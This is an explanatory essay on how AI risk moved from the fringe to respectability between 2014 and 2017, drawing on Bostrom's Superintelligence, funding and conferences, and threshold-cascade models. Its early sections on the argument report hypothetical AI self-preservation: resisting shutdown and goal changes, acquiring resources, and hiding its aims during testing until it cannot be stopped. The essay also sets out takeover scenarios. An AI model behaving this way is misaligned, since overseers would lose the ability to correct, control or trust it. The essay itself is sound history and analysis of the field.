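# Why AI risk gained respectability between 2014 and 2017

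## What changed in the standing of AI risk between 2014 and 2017?

AI risk is the danger that highly capable artificial intelligence escapes human control, with human extinction as the worst case. For decades the idea appeared mainly in science fiction and in the writings of a few philosophers, futurists and programmers, and in early 2014 most AI researchers still dismissed it. By the end of 2017, donors had given tens of millions of dollars to organisations working on it, a leading AI professor ran a centre for it at Berkeley, the big AI conferences had included it in their programmes, and Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had said publicly that it worried them. The reasoning behind the concern, the core of which was in print by 2010, changed far less than its reputation did.

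### The argument

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) considered a robot with a goal that looks harmless, playing chess. The robot chooses its actions by predicting how each would affect its chess playing. It can't play if somebody switches it off, so if it can foresee that happening, it will act to prevent it. It will also resist having its goal changed, because it would play less chess with a different goal. Extra hardware and energy would help it play, as they would help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives no weight to the people it might hurt along the way. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to have its own goal erased, but thought nobody was likely to build one.

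Eliezer Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a machine could kill everyone out of indifference rather than resentment, because people need scarce resources to stay alive and the machine might have other uses for them. Testing would offer limited protection, since a machine whose makers would destroy it if they knew its aims has a reason to behave well until it is too powerful to stop.

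All this assumes a machine powerful enough to achieve its goals. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described how one might arise. As Yudkowsky and colleagues summarise him, machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers have quoted this condition ever since, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* reproduces it.

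In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In his example of a badly chosen goal, which became famous, a superintelligence built only to make paperclips would resist any attempt to change that goal, and would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom also noted that a machine that started with a friendly goal would have every reason to keep it, just as a true friend does not try to become someone who wishes you harm. The first choice of goal therefore matters a great deal, because the makers may not be able to change it later.

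The argument depends on several assumptions that a critic can attack. The machine must have a definite goal, and Bostrom admitted that humans often have no identifiable top goal, so his reasoning need not apply to them. The machine must also foresee what its makers will do and be able to defeat them, and the makers must have chosen its goal badly. Bostrom thought that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that diminishing returns could slow this step, and that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within a few decades. They asked only that people not rule it out. These writers did not want AI research to stop. Bostrom ends his paper by recommending that superintelligence be developed "with great care, as soon as possible", since it might help with other dangers.

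### Its standing before 2014

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was one of two small organisations that did most to sustain the argument about AI risk. Yudkowsky and two associates founded it in 2000, at first to build a "Friendly" AI themselves. It later turned to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI, and in 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Timelines Wiki describes the field in those years as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. That association probably made it harder for people in the field to get university jobs.

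The other organisation was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 with money for three years. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the early staff consisted of three salaried researchers besides the director. They took on less relevant topics to pay the bills and felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. He writes that many of FHI's subjects met with "sneers of derision", and that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, the research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm.

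In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, a 2016 blog post, Omohundro recalled listeners who stood up red in the face and screamed that economics does not describe intelligence. Others told him that he was treating machines as if they were people, or that his point held only for creatures that had evolved. He had expected his listeners to agree that there was a problem and start designing safer systems.

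Sandberg and Omohundro are both advocates looking back, and people who feel vindicated tend to remember their opponents as ruder than they were. Sandberg says his own account is not unbiased. Other facts suggest that AI risk's standing was low but well above zero, and that a few serious people in AI were listening before any of the events that usually get the credit. Oxford University Press published Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in 2008. The leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in its third edition, at the end of 2009. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the new AI company DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011, and Russell gave the keynote at another Oxford meeting in September 2013. Google set up an AI ethics board when it bought DeepMind in January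 2014.

Very few people worked on AI safety, however. In *An Astounding Year*, a MIRI post from July 2015, MIRI's director Nate Soares estimated that fewer than five people had worked full-time a year earlier on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what people intend. Soares was writing just before a fundraiser and had a reason to make the contrast sharp, and the count depends on what one includes. But his estimate fits what else is known about staffing. MIRI's research team still had only three people when he wrote, and FHI had hired two technical safety researchers, in 2011 and 2012.

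Four scientists made a similar complaint in the spring of 2014. In *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that little serious research went on outside a few non-profit institutes. They named MIRI, FHI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the new Future of Life Institute (FLI). They asked whether humanity would just promise to leave the lights on if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades. The four were hardly neutral observers. As the University of Cambridge (2014) noted, three of them sat on the advisory board of its own centre, and Tegmark was also FLI's president.

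### The events in order

Most of the dates below follow Timelines Wiki, which has no entry for AlphaGo. Eugene Wei's blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* quoted the scientists' article in April 2014, before The Independent published its version on 1 May.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek publish their article |
| July–September 2014 | Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* comes out |
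| October 2014 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, calls AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" |
| 2 December 2014 | Hawking tells the BBC that advanced AI could end the human race |
| 2–5 January 2015 | FLI holds a conference in Puerto Rico; an open letter on research priorities follows |
| January 2015 | Musk gives FLI $10 million for research |
| 28 January 2015 | Bill Gates says that superintelligence concerns him |
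| 1 July 2015 | FLI announces its first grants, about $7 million for 37 teams |
| 11 December 2015 | Musk, the investor Sam Altman and others announce OpenAI, a research laboratory |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| 6 May 2016 | The foundation Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority for the year |
| 21 June 2016 | Six researchers post the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
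| August 2016 | Russell opens the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley |
| 28 September 2016 | Technology companies announce the Partnership on AI |
| 12 October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on AI |
| 5–8 January 2017 | FLI holds a conference at Asilomar, California, which produces 23 principles |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million |
| 23 July 2017 | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Facebook, calls talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible" |
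| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants MIRI $3.75 million over three years |

A list like this makes AI risk look more widely accepted than it was, because chronologies of a field record its milestones and omit rejected papers and students whose supervisors steered them to other topics. Zuckerberg's remark is one of the few hostile items that Timelines Wiki records for these years.

### Respectable to whom?

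The events also differ greatly in kind. A billionaire's remark and a technical paper both draw attention to a subject, but they change its standing in different ways. A subject is respectable when people can discuss, study or fund it without losing professional standing. Respectability is easy to confuse with three other things.

AI risk had been famous since at least 1984, when *The Terminator* featured a murderous computer network, but that fame was partly a burden. Hawking and his co-authors tied their article to a new Johnny Depp film and then had to open by asking readers not to dismiss the idea as science fiction.

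AI risk gained standing even though experts still disagreed about it. In September 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni attacked Bostrom's book in *MIT Technology Review*, and Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered him there in November. Neither side persuaded the other, but professionals were debating the subject in a reputable magazine, a sign that it had some standing. Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, disagreed in a more unusual way. His *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018) rejects the usual technical framing and blames the economic system in which companies build AI. Pueyo grants that superintelligence might seem fanciful, but justifies taking it seriously partly by pointing out that recognised scholars and key figures in the AI industry had recently endorsed the possibility. Their standing let him raise the subject in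 a sustainability journal, even though he disagreed with most of them.

The third is priority. People can respect a subject and still rank it near the bottom of their list. Some donors even found AI risk more attractive because others gave it low priority. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, explains in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that it thought the topic worth a look because the stakes were potentially high and few others seemed to be paying attention.

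Standing also depends on who is judging. The public and the press are the easiest audience to reach, since a newspaper risks little by printing a warning from a famous physicist. AI researchers are harder to reach, and their opinion matters more to anyone who wants a career in the field, because they review papers and make appointments. By mid-2015 there were signs that their attitudes were changing. Soares reported that AAAI, the leading scientific society in AI, had hosted its first workshop on safety and ethics, and that two other major conferences, IJCAI and NIPS, were about to hold their first sessions on AI safety. FLI received almost 300 proposals when it offered its first grants, according to Tegmark (2015) in *And the winners are…*, though applying for money shows only that the applicants were willing to be associated with the subject.

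Private donors answer to few people, and the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn had long been paying for work on AI risk that hardly any academic body would fund. Universities are a better gauge of the subject's respectability because they take such money but also have a reputation to guard. On 1 July 2015 the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) advertised a £1 million grant from FLI to FHI and its Cambridge counterpart, and presented it as a step towards making FHI the largest institute of its kind in the world. Universities publicise most large gifts, but Oxford might have mentioned this one more quietly if it had found the subject embarrassing.

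Governments took up AI risk later. The White House science office co-sponsored a public workshop on AI safety and control at Carnegie Mellon University in June 2016, and President Obama discussed AI risk with the head of the MIT Media Lab that August. The October reports covered AI policy in general, so publishing them did not mean that a government accepted that AI might escape control. The four audiences could change their views at different times and for different reasons, so a cause that explains the newspaper headlines of 2014 may explain little about the conference programmes of 2015.

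### Six explanations

Six explanations compete for the credit, and several of them could be true together.

- Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came at the right moment and gave the worry a careful, book-length statement by an Oxford professor.
- Famous people, above all Hawking, Musk and Gates, lent the subject their names.
- Deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, advanced so fast after 2012 that very capable machines stopped looking like a remote prospect.
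- FLI's conferences brought AI researchers together with the people who worried about AI, and let each see how many others took the matter seriously.
- Donors, with Musk and Open Philanthropy at their head, paid for research and so gave academics a practical reason to take it up.
- Advocates softened their wording, from extinction and superintelligence to "robust and beneficial" AI and concrete engineering problems, and so asked their colleagues to swallow a good deal less.

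## How does a dismissed idea become respectable, and how can the causes be told apart?

All six explanations are easy to believe in hindsight, which is a reason to be careful with them. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) noticed that revolutions are also easy to explain afterwards. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later he was gone. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to survive it. Writers later found it easy to explain the Shah's fall by corruption, a brutal secret police and lopsided economic policies, although these were already largely known in 1977.

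Kuran's own explanation was that many Iranians had hidden their opposition from one another as well as from the government. AI researchers had only their colleagues to fear, but a milder form of the same concealment might explain why the standing of AI risk changed so much faster than the arguments for it.

### Why people keep quiet

Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a preference different from the one you would express in a secret ballot. In his model, people weigh how others will treat them for taking a position against the discomfort of betraying their own view. He writes the total as V = R(y) + N(y | x), where x is the private preference, y is the public one, R is the value of the reputation that y brings, and N is the value of integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from x. The sum leaves out the benefit of changing the outcome, because one voice among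 thousands barely affects it. So a researcher who privately thinks AI might escape human control can have a good reason to say nothing, even if she thinks the matter is important.

*The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows what R can look like in a machine learning team. According to the post, bringing up the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) was a faux pas even over lunch. It distracted people, implied that something was wrong with their work, and made them wonder whether the speaker belonged to a crowd they disliked. The post mentions James Damore, an engineer whom Google fired in August 2017, so it describes colleagues from the end of the period or later. If the account is typical, some of the embarrassment outlasted the years in which AI risk supposedly became respectable.

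Silence also misleads other people. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gives the example of villagers who adopt family planning but hide it for fear of being known as one of the few who have. Neighbours who would gladly follow them don't, because they can't see how many have already adopted it. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, called it pluralistic ignorance when many people privately hold a view but wrongly think that few others do. Suppose that 30 researchers out of 100 worry about AI risk, and that each would say so if she thought ten colleagues agreed with her. If each believes that only two do, all 30 stay silent, and each takes the others' silence as evidence that few agree.

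Telling each of the 30 the true number separately might not be enough. Each would then know that others shared her view, but not whether the others knew this too, so she might still expect to be alone if she spoke up. They lack common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. An announcement in a room where they can all see one another listening would create it. A conference or an open letter could therefore change what researchers say without giving them any new arguments.

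### A model with a hundred people

Granovetter modeled how much can depend on such expectations. His main example is a riot, but the model covers any yes-or-no decision whose drawbacks or benefits depend on how many others have made the same choice. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if no one else has, and someone with a threshold of 80 waits for 80 others.

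Suppose 100 AI researchers are deciding whether to say publicly that AI risk deserves study. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak first, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one researcher at each. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks, which is enough for the one with threshold 1 to speak. Those two are enough for the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

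If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first researcher still speaks, but nobody else does, because they are all waiting for at least two speakers. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet a journalist who visited both groups would describe the first as a field alarmed about AI and the second as a field with a single crank in it.

The general rule is r(t+1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of people who have acted by step t and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. The process stops when F(r) equals r. Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions of thresholds with an average of 25. When the thresholds lie close together, at most about six people out of 100 end up acting. Once the standard deviation, which measures their spread, passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, even though the average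 is still 25. Granovetter points out that a slight change in who is in the crowd could have this effect, and that nobody would think to name so small a change as the cause. All six explanations for the rise of AI risk are conspicuous, so the list may well omit something less noticeable that mattered.

In these examples nobody changes their mind. A threshold is a disposition to act under certain conditions, and Granovetter warns against assuming that people's dispositions have changed because their behaviour has. A field could go from near silence to open discussion of AI risk while its members' private estimates of the danger hardly changed. Granovetter also cites the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think crime was right or particularly want to commit it, but couldn't admit this to the group without losing status. A fashionable subject can attract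 insincere support in much the same way.

People can also change their behavior at the same time because they are responding to the same event rather than to one another. Granovetter takes an example from Max Weber, in which people on a street put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. He accepts that his threshold model is of little interest where most thresholds are at 0 or 100 percent, because people then hardly depend on others. Researchers might likewise have begun to worry about AI risk separately, each after seeing the same rapid progress in deep learning.

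Telling the two apart takes better data than anyone seems to have about AI researchers. Thresholds are hard to measure in advance, and Granovetter concedes that inferring them from the order in which people acted is tautological. The best test he reports used records of the month in which each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. David Dozier estimated thresholds from women's characteristics in 18 of the villages and used them to predict the outcome in the other five. The predictions beat ordinary statistical methods when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and did worse when they explained less. Nobody could have measured some of the characteristics beforehand. For AI risk, then, the model is useful mainly for showing what one can't infer from public behaviour.

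### The respectability cascade and the quiet route

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls one version of this process a *respectability cascade*. It begins when a fair number of people hold a view that respectable people can't voice. At first, only people with no reputation to lose say it openly. Critics attack them, but they withstand the attacks, which encourages slightly more respectable people to speak up. Eventually anyone can express the view with few consequences.

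In two posts in May 2021, Alexander applied the idea to opponents of social-justice activism and, more tentatively, to the decline of 1950s conformity in America. He guessed that the latter change spread from "a few mad geniuses" through artists, academics and journalists to the general public, and reached the government last. Neither discussion is about AI, so applying the pattern to AI risk requires a separate argument. Alexander also attended FLI's Asilomar conference in 2017, and his report on it provides firsthand evidence about AI researchers.

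The order of events fits loosely, with Yudkowsky first, followed by Bostrom, Russell and finally the White House. Hawking fits badly, because he was one of the most admired scientists alive and spoke up before most AI researchers. Granovetter's remarks on strikes may explain this. He expects teachers with tenure to have lower thresholds than teachers without it, since they have less to fear. A famous physicist who will never need a job in a computer science department can likewise speak as freely as an outsider.

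The more serious doubt is whether fairly many people already held the view, as Alexander's explanation requires. If few AI researchers were privately worried in 2014, there was little hidden worry for a cascade to bring into the open, and something else must have changed their minds. Their private beliefs therefore matter more than any list of public statements.

Advocates can also try to persuade elites quietly. They keep their strangest members out of public view, write in the accepted academic style, as FHI's early staff did, and win over a few well-placed people who can later vouch for the subject. Believers in this approach think outspoken pioneers give the subject a bad name that later advocates have to overcome, while believers in the cascade think pioneers face the first attacks and make it safer for the next person to speak. Yudkowsky could have had both effects, on different audiences.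 A cascade can also be started deliberately. In a later post about words that come to count as slurs, quoted in Reason, Alexander wrote of holding out until one can start a "virtuous" cascade.

Advocates still disagree about this. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) complains that most AI policy organisations act as if persuasion were the main obstacle, and so care a great deal about respectability. He says most politicians and members of the public have never heard of the danger. Alfour is defending his own work, since he devised a campaign for the group ControlAI on the opposite principle.

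### Four tests for a cause

A cause has to come before its effect, so AlphaGo's victory in 2016 can't explain why so many researchers sent FLI proposals for safety research in 2015. But a lead or lag of a few weeks proves little, because drafts circulate before a book comes out and donors often promise money well before they announce it.

The cause must also have reached the people whose behaviour changed. Granovetter illustrates why with a man who will join a riot once half the crowd has joined. In a crowd of 100, 48 have joined, which is too few. But he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them are rioting, and he gives a friend twice the weight of a stranger. With that weighting, the rioters count for 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so he joins. AI researchers presumably give their colleagues extra weight in the same way. A warning from Hawking on the BBC may have moved newspaper readers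 a good deal but conference reviewers hardly at all, and anyone who uses it to explain the reviewers' change has to show how its influence spread to them.

Cases where the proposed cause was present but the effect did not follow are often more informative than the success itself. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and AI researchers still mostly ignored his account decades later. A clear statement of the argument by a capable mathematician was therefore not enough to make the idea respectable, so anyone who credits Bostrom's book has to explain what was different in 2014.

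A single failure doesn't rule out a cause, though, and is much weaker evidence than several failures under varied conditions, because chance plays a large part when people wait for others to act. Granovetter imagines a large population in which thresholds run from 0 to 99 percent, with 1 percent of people at each, and draws crowds of 100 from it at random. A crowd has a 37 percent chance of containing nobody willing to go first, and a further 14 percent chance of containing one person who acts and nobody who will follow. So about half of these crowds do nothing or almost nothing, though they come from the same population as the crowds that riot.

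Testimony is most reliable when the witness had little reason to flatter the cause. Organisers tend to remember their own conference as the turning point, and a charity's director has a reason to please donors. A critic's complaint that Musk's money distorted the field is better evidence that the money mattered than a grateful recipient's praise. Statements made before the outcome was clear are also better evidence than memoirs, because people who know the outcome find it hard to recall how uncertain it once seemed. Khomeini's private doubts show that even people at the centre of events may not understand why they are winning.

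### Why the causes have no percentage shares

Kuran's model shows why nobody can say what percentage of AI risk's new respectability came from the book and what percentage came from the donors. In the model, three things affect whether people desert a government: what they privately prefer, how well each side rewards its supporters, and how much support they expect the opposition to have. The table gives three of his cases, all of which start with no open opposition. The last column applies his figures to an event that suddenly leads people to expect 30 percent support for the opposition.

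| Situation | Expected support needed to start a bandwagon | Where the bandwagon ends | Effect of expecting 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | No amount is enough | No bandwagon | Dies away |
| Private opinion has shifted | Over 50% | 80% | Dies away |
| Rewards have improved as well | Over 20% | 100% | Everyone joins |

In the bottom row, everyone joins only because the event and the improved rewards occur together. Without the event, the opposition would have stayed at zero, and without the improved rewards, the event's effect would have faded. Each cause therefore made the whole difference, so their shares add up to 200 percent. If two such events had happened together, however, each would seem to deserve no credit, because either would have been enough without the other. Economists have formulas that divide a joint result by averaging over the possible combinations of causes,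 but using one here would require knowing how AI risk would have fared under every combination of the six.

In Kuran's model, a large enough improvement in rewards can start a bandwagon without a triggering event, but a shift in private opinion can't start one by itself. If AI researchers behaved at all like this, a persuasive book or impressive results in deep learning could have changed many minds without much visible effect until grants made the subject worth taking up or a conference revealed how many others were interested. People might then have credited the conference with changing opinions that it had only revealed. The evidence can still show that a cause came early enough and reached the right people, and sometimes that the change would have come later without it.

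## How much did Bostrom's "Superintelligence" do?

*Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a different book. In 2009 Bostrom was writing about existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and had sketched chapters on topics including bioengineering and nanotechnology. The AI chapter kept growing while several of the others came to seem less compelling. Bostrom eventually pasted it into a new file, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile by Khatchadourian (2015). A study group at FHI discussed the work in progress, and Sandberg says an early manuscript circulated at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011. Oxford University Press had bought the book by November 2013. It came out in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September.

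### What Bostrom argued

The book opens with an unfinished fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help and protect them. Finding an egg looks hard enough, so they put off studying how to tame an owl until they have one. Bostrom then compares several routes to superintelligence, including genetic enhancement and emulating whole human brains on computers, and argues that AI is the most plausible.

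Bostrom expresses the speed of the last stage as a fraction. A system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimisation power, the effort going into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it further. At first the effort comes from human developers. Beyond a crossover point most of it comes from the system itself, so the effort grows as the system gets smarter. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a steady rate. Nobody knows how recalcitrance would behave, and Bostrom accepts that the rise in intelligence might be slow. But he takes a fast rise seriously, and thinks a single project might get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world.

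Two theses explain why those goals might be bad for people. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine as clever as Einstein could have counting blades of grass as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is Bostrom's version of Omohundro's point that a machine with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and acquire resources. In much of the rest of the book, Bostrom examines ways of controlling such a machine and finds most of the obvious ones unsafe. He told Khatchadourian that even a machine that only answers questions might be dangerous, because it might act on the world to find an answer.

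Bostrom also writes that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and adds in an endnote that he doesn't know which ones.

### Who bought it

*Superintelligence* was an unlikely commercial success. The blog Popular Science Books warned in its July 2014 review that the book wasn't really popular science and that most of it read like a textbook for students of philosophy or AI. The bookseller NHBS quotes newspaper critics who called it "a damn hard read" and an "improbable bestseller".

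The book's best-documented ranking is 17th on The New York Times list of science bestsellers for August 2014. This was a monthly specialist list, so calling *Superintelligence* a "New York Times bestseller", as Bostrom does on the website for his later book *Deep Utopia* (2024), may suggest a larger early readership than *Superintelligence* had. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, which may have caused some of the sales. Many people buy a dense book and never finish it, so the sales show public curiosity about the subject but not whether the book changed anyone's opinion.

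### Were the arguments new?

If the book raised the standing of AI risk, it might have done so by offering new arguments, by collecting old ones in one volume that people could cite, or by associating the arguments with an Oxford professor and Oxford University Press.

Novelty is the weakest of these explanations. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build machines with human-level abilities, knew the earlier writings well and had organised a conference with Bostrom in 2012. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) concluded that Yudkowsky had already put forward all the big ideas in Bostrom's book. Khatchadourian likewise thought Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academia.

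Yudkowsky had made several of the arguments in *Superintelligence* in a 2008 chapter. He warned against imagining an AI as a kind of person, and compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the outcome depends on whether each step sets off more than one further step. He described a machine that is trained to produce smiles and ends up filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He also argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with that between Einstein and a superintelligence, a comparison Bostrom repeats. Bostrom had also already published his own two theses in *Minds and Machines* in 2012.

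The book did add material, such as the formula for the speed of self-improvement, a long catalogue of control methods, and surveys asking AI experts when they expected human-level machines. The surveys impressed at least one reader, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth. In *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, the first point he listed as standing out was that experts gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040. He added that such experts were plausibly on the optimistic side.

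Arguments that were stale to Goertzel could still startle and persuade a physicist or company director who had never heard them. Bostrom complained in a short essay, *A Difficult Topic* (2015), that many senior intellectuals were still unaware of recent thinking about superintelligence.

### Was it the format or the credentials?

Before 2014, anyone who wanted to show a colleague the case for worrying about AI had to send a blog post, a conference paper or a chapter from a book about something else. Miles Brundage (2015), then at Arizona State University, reviewed *Superintelligence* for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. He called it by far the best work on these issues to date, and clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than what came before. The book's format also made it convenient to cite. A reviewer for the website Doof Media noted that a typical section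 states a position, outlines the arguments for it and refers the reader to a fuller treatment elsewhere.

But general readers already had a book on AI risk. In October 2013, nine months before *Superintelligence*, Thomas Dunne Books published *Our Final Invention* by James Barrat, an American documentary film-maker, who warned that machines with human-level intelligence or above might exterminate humanity. If AI risk had lacked only an accessible book, Barrat's should have given it much of the respectability it later gained. Yet Brundage mentions Barrat's book once, as an example of a journalistic one, and over the next two years executives and philosophers recommended Bostrom's book to one another instead.

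The reviewer at Doof Media attributed the difference to who was speaking. Critics could dismiss Yudkowsky as a high school dropout who wrote Harry Potter fan fiction, but they could not so easily dismiss an Oxford professor who repeated his ideas. The reviewer thought a long section on the economist Robin Hanson's forecasts fit the book's main argument badly, and suspected that Bostrom had included it because Hanson's academic standing would help. This is a guess, but Bostrom certainly knew about the problem. He told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject and that academics stayed away for fear of being taken for cranks themselves.

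Credentials can't be the whole explanation either. Oxford University Press also published Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, in a volume that Bostrom co-edited. Goertzel points to another case. In 2010 the celebrated philosopher David Chalmers gave a rigorous treatment of the argument that machine intelligence might accelerate beyond human understanding, again without much novelty, and AI researchers did not start holding workshops on it. The table compares these works.

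| Work | Author's position at the time | Form | Before or after deep learning took off in about 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Postdoctoral fellow at Oxford | Paper | Before |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Self-taught, without a degree | Chapter | Before |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Celebrated philosopher | Journal article | Before |
| Barrat, 2013 | Film-maker | Book | After |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Professor at Oxford | Book | After |

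Of the five works, only *Superintelligence* had an eminent academic author, was book-length and appeared after 2012. Five works are too few to show whether its influence depended on all three. Barrat's book is the closest comparison, since the two appeared less than a year apart, and it suggests that Bostrom's credentials mattered. But Bostrom was also the more careful writer, so readers who preferred his book may have been responding to the quality of its reasoning rather than to his university's name.

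### Whom did it persuade?

It is hard to show that the book changed the minds of its famous readers. In early August 2014 Musk praised it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". But he had already told CNBC in June that he invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on a technology that might turn out badly. He did not come to the book as a sceptic, though it may have deepened his concern. Five months after the tweet, he gave FLI $10 million.

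Gates said publicly in January 2015 that superintelligence worried him. Two months later, at a forum in China, he recommended Bostrom's book and wondered how anyone could fail to see the size of the challenge. He may have read the book before January, but these statements don't show that he did. Sam Altman, who had recently taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in 2015 that it was the best thing he had seen on the subject (Ough 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*), which suggests that he had seen other work on it.

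Khatchadourian also reports that two eminent moral philosophers, Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, regarded the book as important. Parfit had a prior connection to Bostrom, who had once lodged in his house, as had Sandberg.

None of these people says in these remarks that he dismissed AI risk until he read Bostrom. The remarks are better evidence that the book gave people who were already uneasy something to recommend. This could still matter a good deal, because a businessman who tweets that AI might be worse than nuclear weapons sounds less eccentric if he can refer his followers to more than 300 pages from a university press. Each public recommendation also shows other readers that they are not alone.

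The book's effects on Bostrom's own career and institute are easier to measure. By 2015 he was travelling abroad nearly every month to speak, including at Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington, and that October he briefed a United Nations committee. Sandberg writes that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. He doesn't separate the book's effect from that of Musk's grant, which FLI distributed and would have needed recipients for even without the book.

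### What academics made of it

At least five journals reviewed the book, including *Minds and Machines* (Thorn's review, *Nick Bostrom*) and the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. These journals deal mostly with philosophy, futures studies or the theory of AI. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which don't review books, so the lack of reviews there is little evidence of what they thought of it.

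Brundage was among the warmest reviewers. He thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people can safely ignore the risks of superintelligence for now. He was less impressed by the book's closing advice to society. Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which is hard to disagree with, but he offers little guidance on which technologies these are or how to slow them down or speed them up.

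Brundage also collected objections to the idea of a sudden takeover. Hanson held that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate components, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who worked on AI risk herself, questioned the formula. Using funding as a rough measure of effort, she found surprisingly little evidence that better-funded technologies progress faster, so a machine that puts more effort into improving itself might not gain much. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that the growing complexity that limits human minds might also limit AI. He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Brundage replied that nobody can settle these questions without a better theory of intelligence, and that a real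 possibility is enough to justify research.

His reply is fair as far as research is concerned, but Goertzel thought that advocates often took formal arguments showing that a terrible outcome is possible and discussed them informally as if they showed it to be likely. He also thought that the dangers Bostrom describes apply to machines that single-mindedly maximise a reward, and that people might build superintelligence in some other way.

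Many AI researchers gave the book a colder reception. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Etzioni, who later used a survey of researchers against Bostrom, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, refused to call it a debate because he thought the subject was religion, and that people were using stories about the end of days to cope with the human condition. In a lecture at Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) argued that science fiction had helped motivate the book's revival of the idea. Bostrom says he dislikes science fiction, and in his 2015 essay he found it bizarre that people felt they had to bring up novels and films whenever they discussed the future of machine intelligence.

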